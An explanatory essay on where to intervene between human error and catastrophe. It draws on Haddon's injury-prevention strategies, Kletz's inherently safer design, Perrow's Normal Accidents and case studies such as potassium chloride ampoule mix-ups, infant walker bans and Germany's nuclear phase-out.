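# Where to intervene between an error and a catastrophe: prohibition, barriers and mitigation

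## How an error becomes a catastrophe, and where it can be stopped

Hospitals, chemical plants, road agencies and nuclear regulators all have to deal with human mistakes, a few of which kill people. An organisation can ban a dangerous substance or activity so that nobody can misuse it. It can make a mistake harder to commit, or arrange for a colleague or a device to catch it. It can also prepare to treat the damage when a mistake gets through. Since the 1960s, researchers in public health, geography and engineering have tried to put these options in order by tracing the steps from a danger to the harm it does and looking for points where somebody could stop the sequence.

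Their work depends on distinguishing terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *hazard* is a thing or activity that can do damage, such as a stored toxin or a moving vehicle. An *error* is an action or judgement that departs from what the person intended or from what the situation required. An *accident* occurs when a hazard escapes control and begins to do damage. *Damage* is the resulting injury or loss, and it becomes a catastrophe when those who suffer it cannot recover, as when a patient dies or a species goes extinct. The *error-to-harm chain* is the whole sequence from the existence of the hazard to the final damage. An *intervention point* is any step at which a measure can stop the sequence or weaken what follows.

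A common hospital task shows the difference between a hazard, an error, an accident and damage. A nurse must dissolve a powdered antibiotic before injecting it, usually in sterile water or a weak salt solution. The same shelf holds ampoules (small sealed containers) of concentrated potassium chloride. Doctors use potassium chloride to treat low blood potassium, but staff must dilute it and run it slowly into a vein, because a rapid injection of the concentrate can stop the heart. The nurse means to pick up water but picks up the potassium chloride instead. The concentrate is the hazard and picking it up is the error. The accident begins only when the liquid enters the vein, and the damage is the resulting harm to the heart.

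New Zealand health authorities warned in the *Updated Potassium Chloride Concentrated Injection Alert* (2008) that potassium chloride ampoules can look very similar to those of sodium chloride and water for injection. The Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care described potassium chloride as the drug most commonly implicated in fatal incidents in acute care in its *High risk medication alert intravenous potassium chloride* (2003).

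### Why most errors end in nothing

Even with a drug this dangerous, most recorded errors do little harm. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, a study of critical care, found that 440 of 7,623 reported medication incidents involved potassium. Of these, 105 were classed as "wrong medicine" errors. One had serious consequences for the patient, two had moderate consequences, 20 had minor consequences and 82 had no known consequences.

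In these figures, "wrong medicine" is a wider category than the wrong ampoule, and it includes 15 near misses. Critical care patients are also among the most closely watched in any hospital. Staff ordered extra laboratory tests in 33 of the 105 cases and gave additional medicines in 12. The study is therefore good evidence that most reported mix-ups end without serious harm when patients are closely watched, but poor evidence about what an injection of concentrate does to a patient on an ordinary ward at night.

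Part of the explanation is that an error can cause a catastrophe only if a hazard is within reach. A nurse who takes the wrong ampoule from a shelf of water and salt solution has made much the same slip, but the patient will probably never notice. Another part is that several more things have to go wrong after the slip. Suppose the nurse misses one wrong ampoule in ten on a second look, a colleague misses one in ten of those, and prompt treatment saves half of the patients who receive the injection. Then five wrong picks in a thousand end in death. The numbers are invented, but they show how each step reduces the share of errors that end in death. Multiplying the fractions is valid only if each one refers to the errors that got past the previous step. A colleague who catches nine errors in ten overall may do much worse on the ones the first nurse missed.

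The body itself also tolerates a good deal. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), William Haddon, a physician who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued that most injuries happen when energy (mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant) reaches the body in an amount or at a rate beyond what tissue can bear. Others happen when an agent such as carbon monoxide, or water in a drowning, interferes with the body's normal exchange of energy. Astronauts absorb huge amounts of mechanical energy at launch without harm because the rate stays low enough. Similarly, a quantity of potassium chloride that treats a patient when given over some hours can kill if given in seconds. Haddon credited the idea to Hugh De Haven, who published an analysis in 1942 of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet and realised that survival depended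 on the conditions of the impact as well as the speed.

The size of a mistake is a poor guide to how serious its result will be. The same slip can lead to a discarded syringe or a death, depending on what was on the shelf and what happened next. Wrong picks can occur on a ward for years without visible consequences, and staff may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the arrangement is safe.

### Haddon's ten strategies

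Haddon thought that his predecessors had spent too much effort on the person who started the sequence. He wanted a list of everything that could reduce the damage, whoever was at fault. A first version, "On the Escape of Tigers", came out in 1970 and dealt only with harmful releases of energy. In 1980 Haddon extended it to environmental hazards of every kind, from germs and oil spills to weapons. The ten strategies run roughly from the source of the hazard to the aftermath, and each of the examples is his own:

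1. Prevent the hazard from coming into existence: do not produce plutonium.
2. Create less of it: lower the lead content of paint.
3. Keep an existing hazard from getting loose: bolt or timber the roof of a mine.
4. Change how fast the hazard escapes, or where it spreads: fit shutoff valves.
5. Keep the hazard and whatever it threatens apart in space or time: evacuate people.
6. Put a material barrier between them: wear surgeon's gloves.
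7. Change the hazard's basic qualities: set the slats of a crib too close together to strangle a child.
8. Make what is at risk more resistant: immunise people.
9. Start to counter the damage already done: free trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate: rebuild after a fire or an earthquake.

Haddon claimed that these ten strategies cover every possible measure against any environmental hazard. The claim is plausible, but partly because the categories are so broad. Nearly any measure must act on the hazard, on the thing at risk, on the space between them or on the aftermath. The list is more useful for the options it brings to mind than for its completeness. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (2009), the American injury-prevention specialists Carol Runyan and Susan Baker make this case for the strategy at the top. They argue that asking whether a hazard need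 exist at all leads people to question products they had taken for granted, such as all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns and cigarettes.

Haddon also sorted measures by phase. The *pre-event* phase covers the time before the hazard does damage, the *event* phase covers the damaging contact, and the *post-event* phase covers what comes after. For road collisions he called them pre-crash, crash and post-crash. He crossed the phases with the factors (the human, the vehicle or other carrier of the hazard, and the surroundings) to make a grid now known as the Haddon matrix. His example was an industrial machine that can catch a worker's hand. Before the event, a shield over the moving parts keeps the hand out. During the event, an automatic shutoff stops the machine once it has caught the hand. Afterwards, an emergency release frees the hand if it is still stuck, and doctors treat the injury.

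The phases refer to when a measure takes effect, which may be long after it was installed. A roadside pole that breaks away on impact may stand for twenty years before it protects a car's occupants in a fraction of a second. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974), Susan Baker and Haddon objected to the old phrase "accident prevention" because it directed attention to stopping the collision, when many measures could reduce injuries even in a collision that nobody could prevent.

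Measures in both schemes can also be classed as *active* or *passive*, a distinction Haddon began to draw in the early 1960s. An active measure works only if the individual does a good deal, while a passive one requires nothing of the individual. Boiling your own water is active, while purifying the public supply is passive. Haddon thought that public health agencies had consistently found passive measures far more effective. Most of the ten strategies lend themselves to passive measures, as Runyan and Baker point out, because they change surroundings and products rather than habits.

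### A chain that begins with human wants

Haddon's list starts with the hazard, but a group centred on Clark University in Massachusetts started earlier in the chain of causes. The group included the physicist Christoph Hohenemser and the geographers Robert Kates and Roger Kasperson, and worked with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff. Hohenemser, Kasperson and Kates wrote a 1985 chapter called "Causal Structure", which is listed in Clark University's bibliography of the group's work, *Technological Hazards*. A National Academies study of garbage from ships sets out a version of the chain that Kasperson and David Pijawka, a specialist in public administration, published the same year.

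In that version, human needs give rise to wants, and people choose a technology to satisfy those wants. The technology yields a product or waste that can do harm. An initiating event then leads to a release, people or other organisms come into contact with what escaped, and the contact injures them. Each link is a place to intervene. Kasperson and Pijawka called the earlier interventions "upstream" and the later ones "downstream".

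A simple example is the harm to small animals caught in the plastic rings that hold a six-pack of drinks together. People want drinks that are easy to carry, so a manufacturer uses plastic rings. A sailor throws the rings overboard, and an animal swims into them. To prevent this, shoppers could do without the packaging, the manufacturer could use another material, or the crew could keep their rubbish on board. Once the rings are in the sea, somebody could clear the plastic from the water or cut the animal free. An investigator who began with the sailor's careless act would miss the first two options.

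Kasperson and Pijawka warned that technological hazards offer so many places to intervene that they seem more controllable than floods or earthquakes, and people expect a technical solution whatever the social setting or cost. As a result, they argued, these hazards get less attention and effort than they deserve. This warning applies to any list of strategies, including Haddon's, because people can mistake a long list of possible measures for protection.

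The two schemes fit together fairly well, and the measures in both fall into three broad kinds. *Prohibition* means banning the hazard or never creating it, so that no error can release it. *Mitigation* means limiting, treating or repairing damage once an accident has begun. *Intermediate measures* are everything between prohibition and mitigation.

| Link in the Clark chain | Haddon's strategies that act there | Kind of measure |
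|---|---|---|
| Human wants | None | Prohibition, if the hazard then never comes into being |
| Choice of technology | Prevent creation; create less; change basic qualities | Prohibition for the first, intermediate for the rest |
| Initiating event and release | Prevent escape; change its rate or spread | Intermediate |
| Exposure | Separate in space or time; interpose a barrier | Intermediate |
| Consequences | Raise resistance; counter the damage; repair | Intermediate for the first, mitigation for the rest |

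Seven of Haddon's ten strategies fall between banning a thing and cleaning up after it, so a debate limited to those two options leaves out most of his list. The count doesn't prove that the middle strategies matter most, since he could have drawn his categories more finely or more coarsely.

### One ampoule, step by step

Nearly every step in the potassium chloride mix-up offers a chance to intervene. The first step is when a doctor wants to give potassium to a patient who needs it. If the patient can swallow, the doctor can often prescribe it by mouth, and then the ward needs no concentrate for that patient. This reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate errors. *Focus on patient safety*, from the French health authority (Haute Autorité de Santé), reports that staff still misuse potassium chloride in its oral form as well as by injection.

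For patients who need potassium through a vein, a hospital can stock either ampoules of concentrate for nurses to dilute or bags that a manufacturer or pharmacy has already diluted. ISMP Canada, a body that works on medication safety, advised hospitals to keep enough standard premixed bags on hand, store them away from plain fluids, and remove the concentrate from patient care areas. Premixed bags still carry a milder form of the original hazard, because staff can mistake one bag of clear liquid for another.

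A complete ban would remove the hazard from the whole health service. British politicians came close to discussing one in July 2004, when Lord MacKenzie of Culkein asked the government in Parliament whether it would ban the supply of potassium chloride in vials similar to those used for water for injection (Hansard, 2004). His question was about the container, not the drug. Lord Warner, answering for the government, pointed out that some procedures, such as cardiac bypass surgery, require the concentrate. Surgeons use the same property that makes it deadly elsewhere.

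A hospital can still impose a limited ban by taking the concentrate off general wards and keeping it only in the pharmacy and the few units that need it. The measured results of this change bear on the case for removing hazards altogether. On a general ward the change amounts to prohibition, because the concentrate is no longer there for a nurse to pick up by mistake. The hazard still exists in the hospital as a whole, so at that scale the measure is separation in space, the fifth on Haddon's list. Many arguments over whether a ban is "possible" arise because the speakers have areas of different sizes in mind.

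Where the concentrate remains on hand, the next measures aim to prevent the mix-up itself. British ampoules already carried an instruction to dilute them, but mix-ups still happened. According to Hansard's *Potassium chloride solution*, the Department of Health later told Parliament that the National Patient Safety Agency had agreed new standards with the drug regulator and the industry. Strong solutions would carry a distinctive red "K" and suitable warnings, and premixed infusions would have labels to distinguish them from fluids without potassium. For critical care areas that must hold the concentrate, ISMP Canada suggested locking it in a cupboard, requiring two people to sign for each withdrawal, or both.

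Each of these intermediate measures is a *barrier*, one step that an accident has to get past. *Defence in depth* means using several barriers in succession so that the failure of one does not lead to catastrophe. A locked cupboard, a red letter and a second signature form a defence in depth around one drug. How much protection each barrier adds depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the others. If two nurses check the same poorly printed label in the same bad light, both may misread it for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. The cupboard does not share that weakness, because it works by making the nurse stop and ask for a key.

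Barriers also differ in which errors they can stop. The British alert of 2002 followed two kinds of incident, according to NHS Lothian's *Procedures for specific medicines* (2024), a Scottish health board's rules for handling the drug. In one, staff used the concentrate by mistake to dissolve or dilute another medicine. In the other, they meant to add potassium to a bag of fluid but did not mix it in properly. A red "K" helps prevent the first kind but not the second, because the nurse already knows what is in the ampoule. Premixed bags guard against both, because nobody on the ward handles the concentrate. Another kind of error starts with the doctor's order. ISMP Canada told hospitals to treat an order such as "KCl 40 mEq IV now" (a dose of potassium chloride into a vein, at once) as incomplete, because it does not specify dilution or rate. A hospital that counts its barriers without checking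 which errors each one stops could easily overestimate its protection.

Once the liquid is in the syringe, fewer options remain. Water, salt solution and potassium chloride are all clear, so neither nurse can tell them apart by sight. A habit of injecting slowly would reduce the rate of release and might leave time to stop if the patient complains of pain or the heart monitor changes. No vaccine protects the heart against potassium, so raising resistance, which worked so well against infectious disease, has almost nothing to offer here.

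After that, only mitigation is possible. Staff stop the injection, give calcium to steady the heart and insulin with glucose to move potassium out of the blood, and begin resuscitation if the heart has stopped. These treatments work best if somebody realises within moments what was in the syringe. A nurse who still believes it held water has no reason to suspect potassium, so the error that caused the accident also delays the rescue. A patient who survives may need long rehabilitation for brain damage caused by lack of oxygen.

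Errors with the drug continue despite numerous guidelines and corrective measures. The Haute Autorité de Santé found ten serious events involving potassium chloride in its own database, but considered this an obvious underestimate because the French medicines agency had registered 150. Without the number of doses hospitals gave, these figures are not enough to tell whether the guidelines reduced the rate of such events.

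### What the list cannot decide

Haddon cautioned that his strategies help people think, identify options and teach, but do not provide a formula for action in a particular case, because each case has its own merits. He also cautioned that the list cannot be used to decide whether a society should reduce some kind of damage. It is useful after that decision, when people are looking for the means.

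Strategies that come earlier in the numbering are not always better, as Haddon's own example of poliomyelitis shows. Closing swimming pools acted early in the sequence, by keeping children away from the virus. Vaccination acted later but was more effective, because it did not depend on children continuing to behave differently. For potassium chloride, the list includes both the red "K" and the removal of the ampoule, but a hospital cannot learn from it how many lives each would save, what it would cost, or what would happen to a patient who urgently needs potassium when the pharmacy is shut.

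Haddon's second caution was that the strategies concern how to reduce damage, which he regarded as substantially different from what causes it. People can often reduce damage while knowing little about how it arises. Pasteurisation protects milk drinkers even if nobody knows which germs the milk contained. Police can clear the streets around a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes. A hospital can likewise take the ampoule off the shelf before finding out whether the nurse was tired, hurried or badly trained.

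This is an advantage over looking for someone to blame, but it has limits, and Haddon granted that knowing the causes is often useful. The hospital that relied on a red "K" would still have to learn about the badly mixed bags to see what the letter failed to prevent. Choosing among partial measures requires a good deal of knowledge about how errors happen, much more than removing a hazard does.

The public often prefers to avoid that choice. According to a National Academies chapter on understanding hazards, people who called on government to act wanted simple measures, such as banning a food, supplying pure water or condemning a bridge. That simple view became harder to maintain as knowledge of the alternatives grew, because a responsible decision requires knowing more than that one option is hazardous. A ban on potassium chloride concentrate is impractical because surgeons need it, and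 mitigation is incomplete because resuscitation fails some patients. The same question of what to do between a ban and mitigation arises with much larger hazards.

Some specialists argue that people give up on removing hazards too soon, and that a determined search for substitutes will often eliminate one that everyone had assumed was necessary. Others, including the nuclear regulators with their five levels of defence, accept that the hazard will stay and surround it with several partial barriers, expecting each to fail occasionally. A third group believes that no organisation can prevent every mistake, so it concentrates on noticing errors early, recovering from them and keeping the damage survivable. The most sceptical specialists argue that serious accidents in complex systems grow out of interactions among many parts, so anyone who looks for a single sequence of steps to interrupt will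 misjudge where the danger lies.

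## The case for removing the hazard

Removing concentrated potassium chloride from a ward prevents every mistake a nurse could make with it there, including mistakes nobody has thought of, so the hospital doesn't have to predict how its staff will go wrong. Red lettering on the ampoule helps only against the errors its designers had in mind.

Removing the hazard matters most where errors are hard to predict. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had handled five threats: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene-splicing research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that, except in a few special cases such as air traffic control, people who manage complex technologies cannot avoid errors because nobody knows at the start what all the possible errors are. An organisation that gives up the hazard doesn't have to guess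 which errors to guard against, as it would if it relied on barriers.

Barriers also have to keep working. If the protections around a hazard have a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously in any given year, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is 1 − 0.999^*T*, which is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. With any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of a disaster approaches certainty if the hazard lasts long enough. In practice, the yearly risk can fall as engineers learn from near misses and rise when managers cut maintenance budgets. But somebody has to keep it down every year for as long as the hazard exists. Removing a hazardous tank, for example, ends the need to inspect and repair it.

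### Designing the hazard out

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, turned this argument into a method for designing factories. An explosion in 1974 at a plant in Flixborough, England, prompted his work. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, to make an ingredient of nylon. A leak formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded and killed 28 people. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, the toll would have been much higher if the explosion had not happened on a Saturday.

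Engineers at the time controlled such hazards with procedures, emergency plans and interlocks, which are devices that block an unsafe operation. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, was more interested in why these plants held so much flammable liquid. The process converted only a small share of the cyclohexane on each pass through the reactor, so the plant had to keep recycling the rest, which Kletz described as getting a series of "free rides". If a plant converts 5 per cent per pass (an invented figure), 20 tonnes must go through the reactor for every tonne that reacts. The liquid was also hot and under pressure, above its normal boiling point, so a leak turned straight into vapour and spray. The low conversion made the process both inefficient and more dangerous, so a better reaction would help with both problems.

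In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Kletz suggested that companies concentrate on eliminating hazards where feasible and rely less on safety systems and procedures (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). Engineers call this approach *inherently safer design*, and Kletz divided it into four kinds of change.

The most direct way to remove a hazard is to *eliminate* the dangerous equipment or operation. Until the 1870s, workers making sodium carbonate had to open a manhole at the top of a column and tip in solid lime, and ammonia vapour could escape as they did so. The industrialist Ludwig Mond suggested pumping in a mixture of lime and water, so nobody had to open the column. Kletz also described two valves on different floors that needed two men to operate them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding between the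 men.

A designer can also *substitute* a safer material. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Sulphuric acid is harmful if it spills, and an operator can add too much of it. Excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve, so the operator cannot overdose the water.

*Using less* of the material, which Kletz called intensification, limits the damage when something goes wrong. A slow reaction usually takes place in a large vessel, but sometimes a long thin tube can replace it. In theory, a pipe 5 centimetres across can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If the pipe breaks, its width limits how fast the contents can escape, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve.

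The last option is to *use milder conditions*, or the same material in a less dangerous form. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the early example of dynamite, which Alfred Nobel made in 1867 by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert material to make it safer to handle. It uses the current names for the four strategies: simplification, substitution, minimisation and moderation.

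Kletz's advice on storage follows from the third of these principles, using less. Chemical plants often make a dangerous intermediate in one step and consume it in the next. A full tank between the two lets one half of the plant run while the other is down, which Kletz regarded as convenient but not essential. The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984 came from a stored intermediate. An episode of Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* about Kletz's work compares a leak of a hundred tons from a tank with the few kilograms, at most, that could have leaked from a broken pipe if the plant had used the chemical as it made it. After Bhopal, many companies drastically reduced their stocks of such intermediates, which suggests that they had not needed them much.

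Kletz distinguished inherent safety from passive safety. He used "passive" for equipment that no person or device has to switch on, a slightly narrower meaning than Haddon's. A water spray against fire is active, because a person or a device must turn it on and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn is inherently safer, because there is no fire to protect against. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) goes further, arguing that backup and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety, and that the best methods often make a system simpler. It cites an earlier book for this ranking, so the claim needs separate evidence.

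Companies were slow to take up the method, even though it can save money as well as lives. Kletz's example was Higee, a compact rotating machine that does the work of a tall distillation column. It could halve the cost of distillation equipment, yet very few units were in use, even in the company that invented it. Distillation equipment is a small part of a project's cost, and managers did not want to risk delaying the whole project for a small percentage saving. Companies had also reorganised themselves around separate businesses, so there was often no central department to pay for a trial. The managers' caution was reasonable, because each would have borne the risk of a new design while the whole company benefited from learning whether it worked.

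Kletz called his principles aims, not panaceas. Higee distillation equipment, for example, has more moving parts than the column it replaces, and ultraviolet light, which can replace flammable solvents in hardening paints, is dangerous in the wrong place. He thought only that engineers could apply the principles more often than they expected.

### The American rule on safer alternatives

Because adoption is slow, a government may consider making companies look for alternatives. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its mind about this several times. Its Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The agency tightened the program in 2017, repealed several major provisions in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

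The 2024 rule brought back a 2017 requirement, repealed in 2019, for a *safer technology and alternatives analysis*, in which a company looks for ways to use inherently safer designs in its process. The requirement applied to certain processes in petroleum, coal and chemical manufacturing. AIHA (2026), an American association for occupational health specialists, notes that companies in sectors with high accident rates also had to put reliable safeguards in place.

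On 24 February 2026 the agency published a proposal to rescind or modify much of this. It would end the analysis for existing facilities, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Public comments closed on 10 April. It was still a proposal on 24 September, when the campaigning law firm Earthjustice updated its page *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Duvall, Lanham and colleagues (2026) note in *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* that several of the obligations at stake begin in May 2027, so companies have had to prepare for duties that may disappear. Court challenges to the 2024 rule have been on hold since March 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

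EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the change partly by a lack of specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidental releases. The agency expects the whole package to save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports the agency's main statistic, that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. By contrast, the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) cites an increase of nearly 50 per cent in recent years in releases that injured or killed people.

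Both figures could be right, because one counts all reportable accidents and the other only those that hurt somebody, and the periods may differ. Neither is evidence about safer alternatives. The agency's figures end before the 2024 rule existed, and they cannot show what companies would have found if required to look. The demand for data is also harder to meet for this kind of measure than for most, because the accidents a company avoids by not building a tank leave no record, whereas an inspector can count how often a relief valve opened and prevented an explosion.

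### Larger hazards and whole technologies

Kletz was advising people who had already decided to make nylon or pesticides. For some hazards, people are still deciding whether to have the technology at all, and the size of the possible damage matters in that decision.

In "On the Escape of Tigers" (1970), Haddon thought that the larger the energy is relative to what the things at risk can withstand, the earlier in his list the measure must come. If a release would be too large for any known means to counter, the only choices left are to prevent people from building up the energy or to prevent it from getting out. For smaller hazards, he did not think that earlier measures are always better.

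Later measures have limited capacity. A helmet can save a cyclist who falls at ordinary speed but won't save someone who falls from an aircraft. A city's hospitals can treat dozens of people with severe burns, but a nuclear explosion could burn tens of thousands that badly. Making the helmet thicker or the burns unit larger soon stops being practical, so the effort has to move towards the source.

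Haddon's claim is a weaker argument for prohibition than it appears, because it leaves two strategies open for the extreme case. A state that keeps nuclear warheads under heavy guard is trying to prevent release, which is an early measure on his list. Whether guarding is enough depends on how reliable it is and how many years it has to last.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made the choice more explicit in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He believed that some complex systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, so he wanted a way to decide which systems to accept. Ohio University's *Book Review* describes the chart he drew. One axis shows *net catastrophic potential*, or how much disaster a technology could cause through the failure of a single part or an unexpected combination of failures. The other shows the *cost of alternatives*, or what it would take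 to get the same benefit another way. Two curves divide the chart into three regions.

| Perrow's category | Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High | Low | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Fairly high | Moderate | Some marine transport, some DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low, or outweighed by the cost of alternatives | High, or unimportant because the potential is low | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

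The second axis makes the scheme useful. Considering danger alone would mean abandoning chemical plants before mines, and no technology would be abandoned if only benefits counted. The second axis also let Perrow recommend living with a dangerous technology without arguing that it was safe.

The weakness of Perrow's chart is in where he placed each system, which depends entirely on a weighing he described as impressionistic. He also counted only accidents, leaving out the steady harm from burning coal and oil because it is spread thinly and happens in normal operation. That is a reasonable limit for a book about accidents, but it weakens the book's recommendation to give up nuclear power. If coal replaces nuclear power, the deaths from coal smoke are part of the harm of the alternative, and neither axis counts them.

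### When a ban is impractical

Morone and Woodhouse described prohibition as the safest and costliest alternative to containing a technology's effects, and they judged it typically impractical. Their five cases partly explain this judgment. One of them, toxic chemicals, covers more than sixty thousand commercial substances. No government could ban them all, though it could ban any one of them fairly easily. Morone and Woodhouse therefore also described weaker versions, such as banning only the most dangerous uses or limiting the total amount. Regulators in the 1970s prohibited certain classes of gene-splicing experiment, then relaxed the restrictions as tests and experience proved reassuring. A temporary ban of this kind sacrifices much less than a permanent one, provided that somebody uses the time to learn about the risk.

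Sometimes a hazard is hard to ban because people would lose its benefits. The Delaney Clause, an American law, forbids adding to food any substance that causes cancer, however small the amount and however useful the substance. Regulators rarely applied it. As chemists learned to detect smaller quantities, they found traces of questionable chemicals in virtually every food. Manufacturers kept adding saccharin and nitrites, which Morone and Woodhouse describe as possible carcinogens with substantial benefits. Nitrites help to prevent botulism in cured meat, so a strict ban would have replaced a small risk of cancer with a risk of food poisoning.

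Such exchanges are common. Robert Kates, in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), warned that people who rely on a single fix usually expect too much of it. They overlook another part of the causal chain, or the fix starts a new chain of hazards. Manufacturers later replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. The exchange was still a good one because it removed the more urgent danger and the second problem could be corrected. A company that reduces its stock of a toxic chemical by ordering smaller deliveries more often may be making a worse exchange, because it moves part of the hazard from a fenced site to public roads.

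A ban also has to be enforced. Removing a substance needs no maintenance if it is physically gone and has no easy way back, but a law against it needs inspectors, courts and a government that doesn't repeal it. Kates wrote in *Managing Technological Hazards* that a decade or more after the United States had created most of its regulatory agencies, there was still considerable doubt that they could set standards and force companies to comply. Morone and Woodhouse found that the EPA had enough staff to examine only a few dozen pesticide chemicals closely each year. An unenforced ban may even increase the danger by driving the activity to places where no safety rules apply.

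Even when everybody obeys a ban, existing stocks remain hazardous. A ban on new asbestos leaves the asbestos in the walls of old buildings, and a country that closes its reactors still has to guard the spent fuel. Prohibition therefore works best early. Refusing to build something means giving up only its expected benefits, while abandoning it later also means writing off the investment and disposing of what remains.

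Removing a hazard is hardest when the people who hold it refuse to join. The United States and a few other countries banned most uses of ozone-damaging gases in spray cans in the 1970s. Other uses continued, and Morone and Woodhouse reported in 1988 that worldwide releases of ozone-damaging substances were as high as they had been at the height of the controversy. Production fell to a small fraction of its peak only under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that every country eventually joined. It helped that a few companies made most of the gases and could sell the substitutes.

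Nuclear weapons have no such substitute. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021, forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use them. By the end of September 2025 it had 74 member states, and another 25 had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had done either, so the treaty binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own. One member, South Africa, once had a small arsenal but dismantled it decades before the treaty.

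Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons hope it will gradually make them shameful to own, and a treaty can change attitudes before any state disarms. But the states that hold these weapons have reasons to be reluctant. A state that disarms alone loses whatever deterrence its weapons gave it, and the fewer warheads remain in the world, the more power a state could gain by hiding a few. Removing the hazard therefore requires nearly all the holders to disarm together, and a way to verify that they have. Until then, guarding the warheads and preventing false alarms remain necessary, even if Perrow was right that nuclear weapons should be abandoned.

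### What removals and bans have done

Hospitals in many countries have removed concentrated potassium chloride from general wards, but there is little direct evidence about the result. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reviewed ten deaths from mishandled potassium chloride in its first *Sentinel Event Alert* (1998). In eight of them, staff had given the concentrate directly. The Commission advised hospitals not to keep it outside the pharmacy without specific safeguards. After a British alert in 2002, Lankshear and colleagues (2005) visited a sample of hospitals and found that they had largely complied with the instruction to remove the concentrate from general wards. This shows that hospitals can make the change, but it does not show how many deaths the change prevented.

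These deaths are so rare that counting them would be a difficult way to tell whether removing the ampoules worked. A hospital that averaged one death every 20 years would have to go about 60 years without one after removal before the probability of such a gap occurring by chance fell below one in twenty. Twenty such hospitals together could reach that point in three years, but only if they reported every death, and the gap between the French databases suggests that many go unreported. Hospitals also introduced premixed bags and new labels at around the same time, so a fall in deaths would not show which measure had caused it. The case for removal on general wards therefore rests mainly on the ampoule being out of reach. That is a good reason to act, but it does not account for errors in the pharmacy or for patients who waited longer for treatment.

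Infant walkers allow a comparison between a ban and a better design. A walker is a wheeled frame in which a baby who cannot yet walk can move quickly across a room, and sometimes fall down a staircase. Canada banned their sale in 2004. The United States allowed them but changed the design. A voluntary 1997 standard called for walkers to be too wide for a doorway or to stop at the edge of a step, and a stricter standard became mandatory in 2010.

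In *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States*, Sims and colleagues (2018) used records from a sample of American emergency departments to estimate that children under 15 months had about 230,700 walker-related injuries between 1990 and 2014. Roughly three quarters of the children had fallen down stairs, and about nine in ten had injured the head or neck. The yearly number of injuries fell by 84.5 per cent between 1990 and 2003, from about 20,650 to 3,200, and injuries from falls down stairs fell by 91 per cent. The average yearly number of injuries was 22.7 per cent lower in the four years after the compulsory standard than in the four years before it.

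Most of that improvement came before the compulsory standard and without any ban, which counts against the view that only removal works. However, around 2,000 children a year were still going to emergency departments with walker injuries at the end of the period, which suggests that measures short of removal were not enough. The paper favoured a ban, but it included no Canadian group, so it cannot show how much lower the American figure would have been under Canadian law. It also noted that parents were using walkers less and that fewer old ones remained in homes, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated from that of the new design using the records. Part of the decline in use may have come from the stationary play centres that manufacturers began to sell instead.

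The argument for banning baby walkers is strong even with these gaps, because a baby without one can play safely on the floor. But a country without nuclear reactors still needs electricity, and Germany's experience shows that the alternative can also be dangerous.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany quickly shut about half of its nuclear capacity, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used a statistical model trained on hourly power plant records to estimate how plants would have run without the first closures. Coal-fired power stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 version of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives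 a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths from pollution still the largest part.

If closing the reactors caused 1,100 deaths a year, keeping them open would have been equally deadly only if accidents killed an average of 1,100 people a year. That would require, for example, a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that killed 1.1 million people. No commonly used estimate for reactor accidents comes near that. The paper also found that the avoided costs of accidents and waste were much smaller than the costs of the closures.

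The study still cannot measure the benefit of avoiding an accident. It relies on other people's estimates, and a reader who distrusts them will not find the comparison decisive. The model also overstates the cost of the closures if they encouraged investment in wind and solar power. Most of the deaths would not have occurred if Germany had shut its coal plants before its reactors, so the study is evidence against closing the reactors first more than against ever giving up nuclear power.

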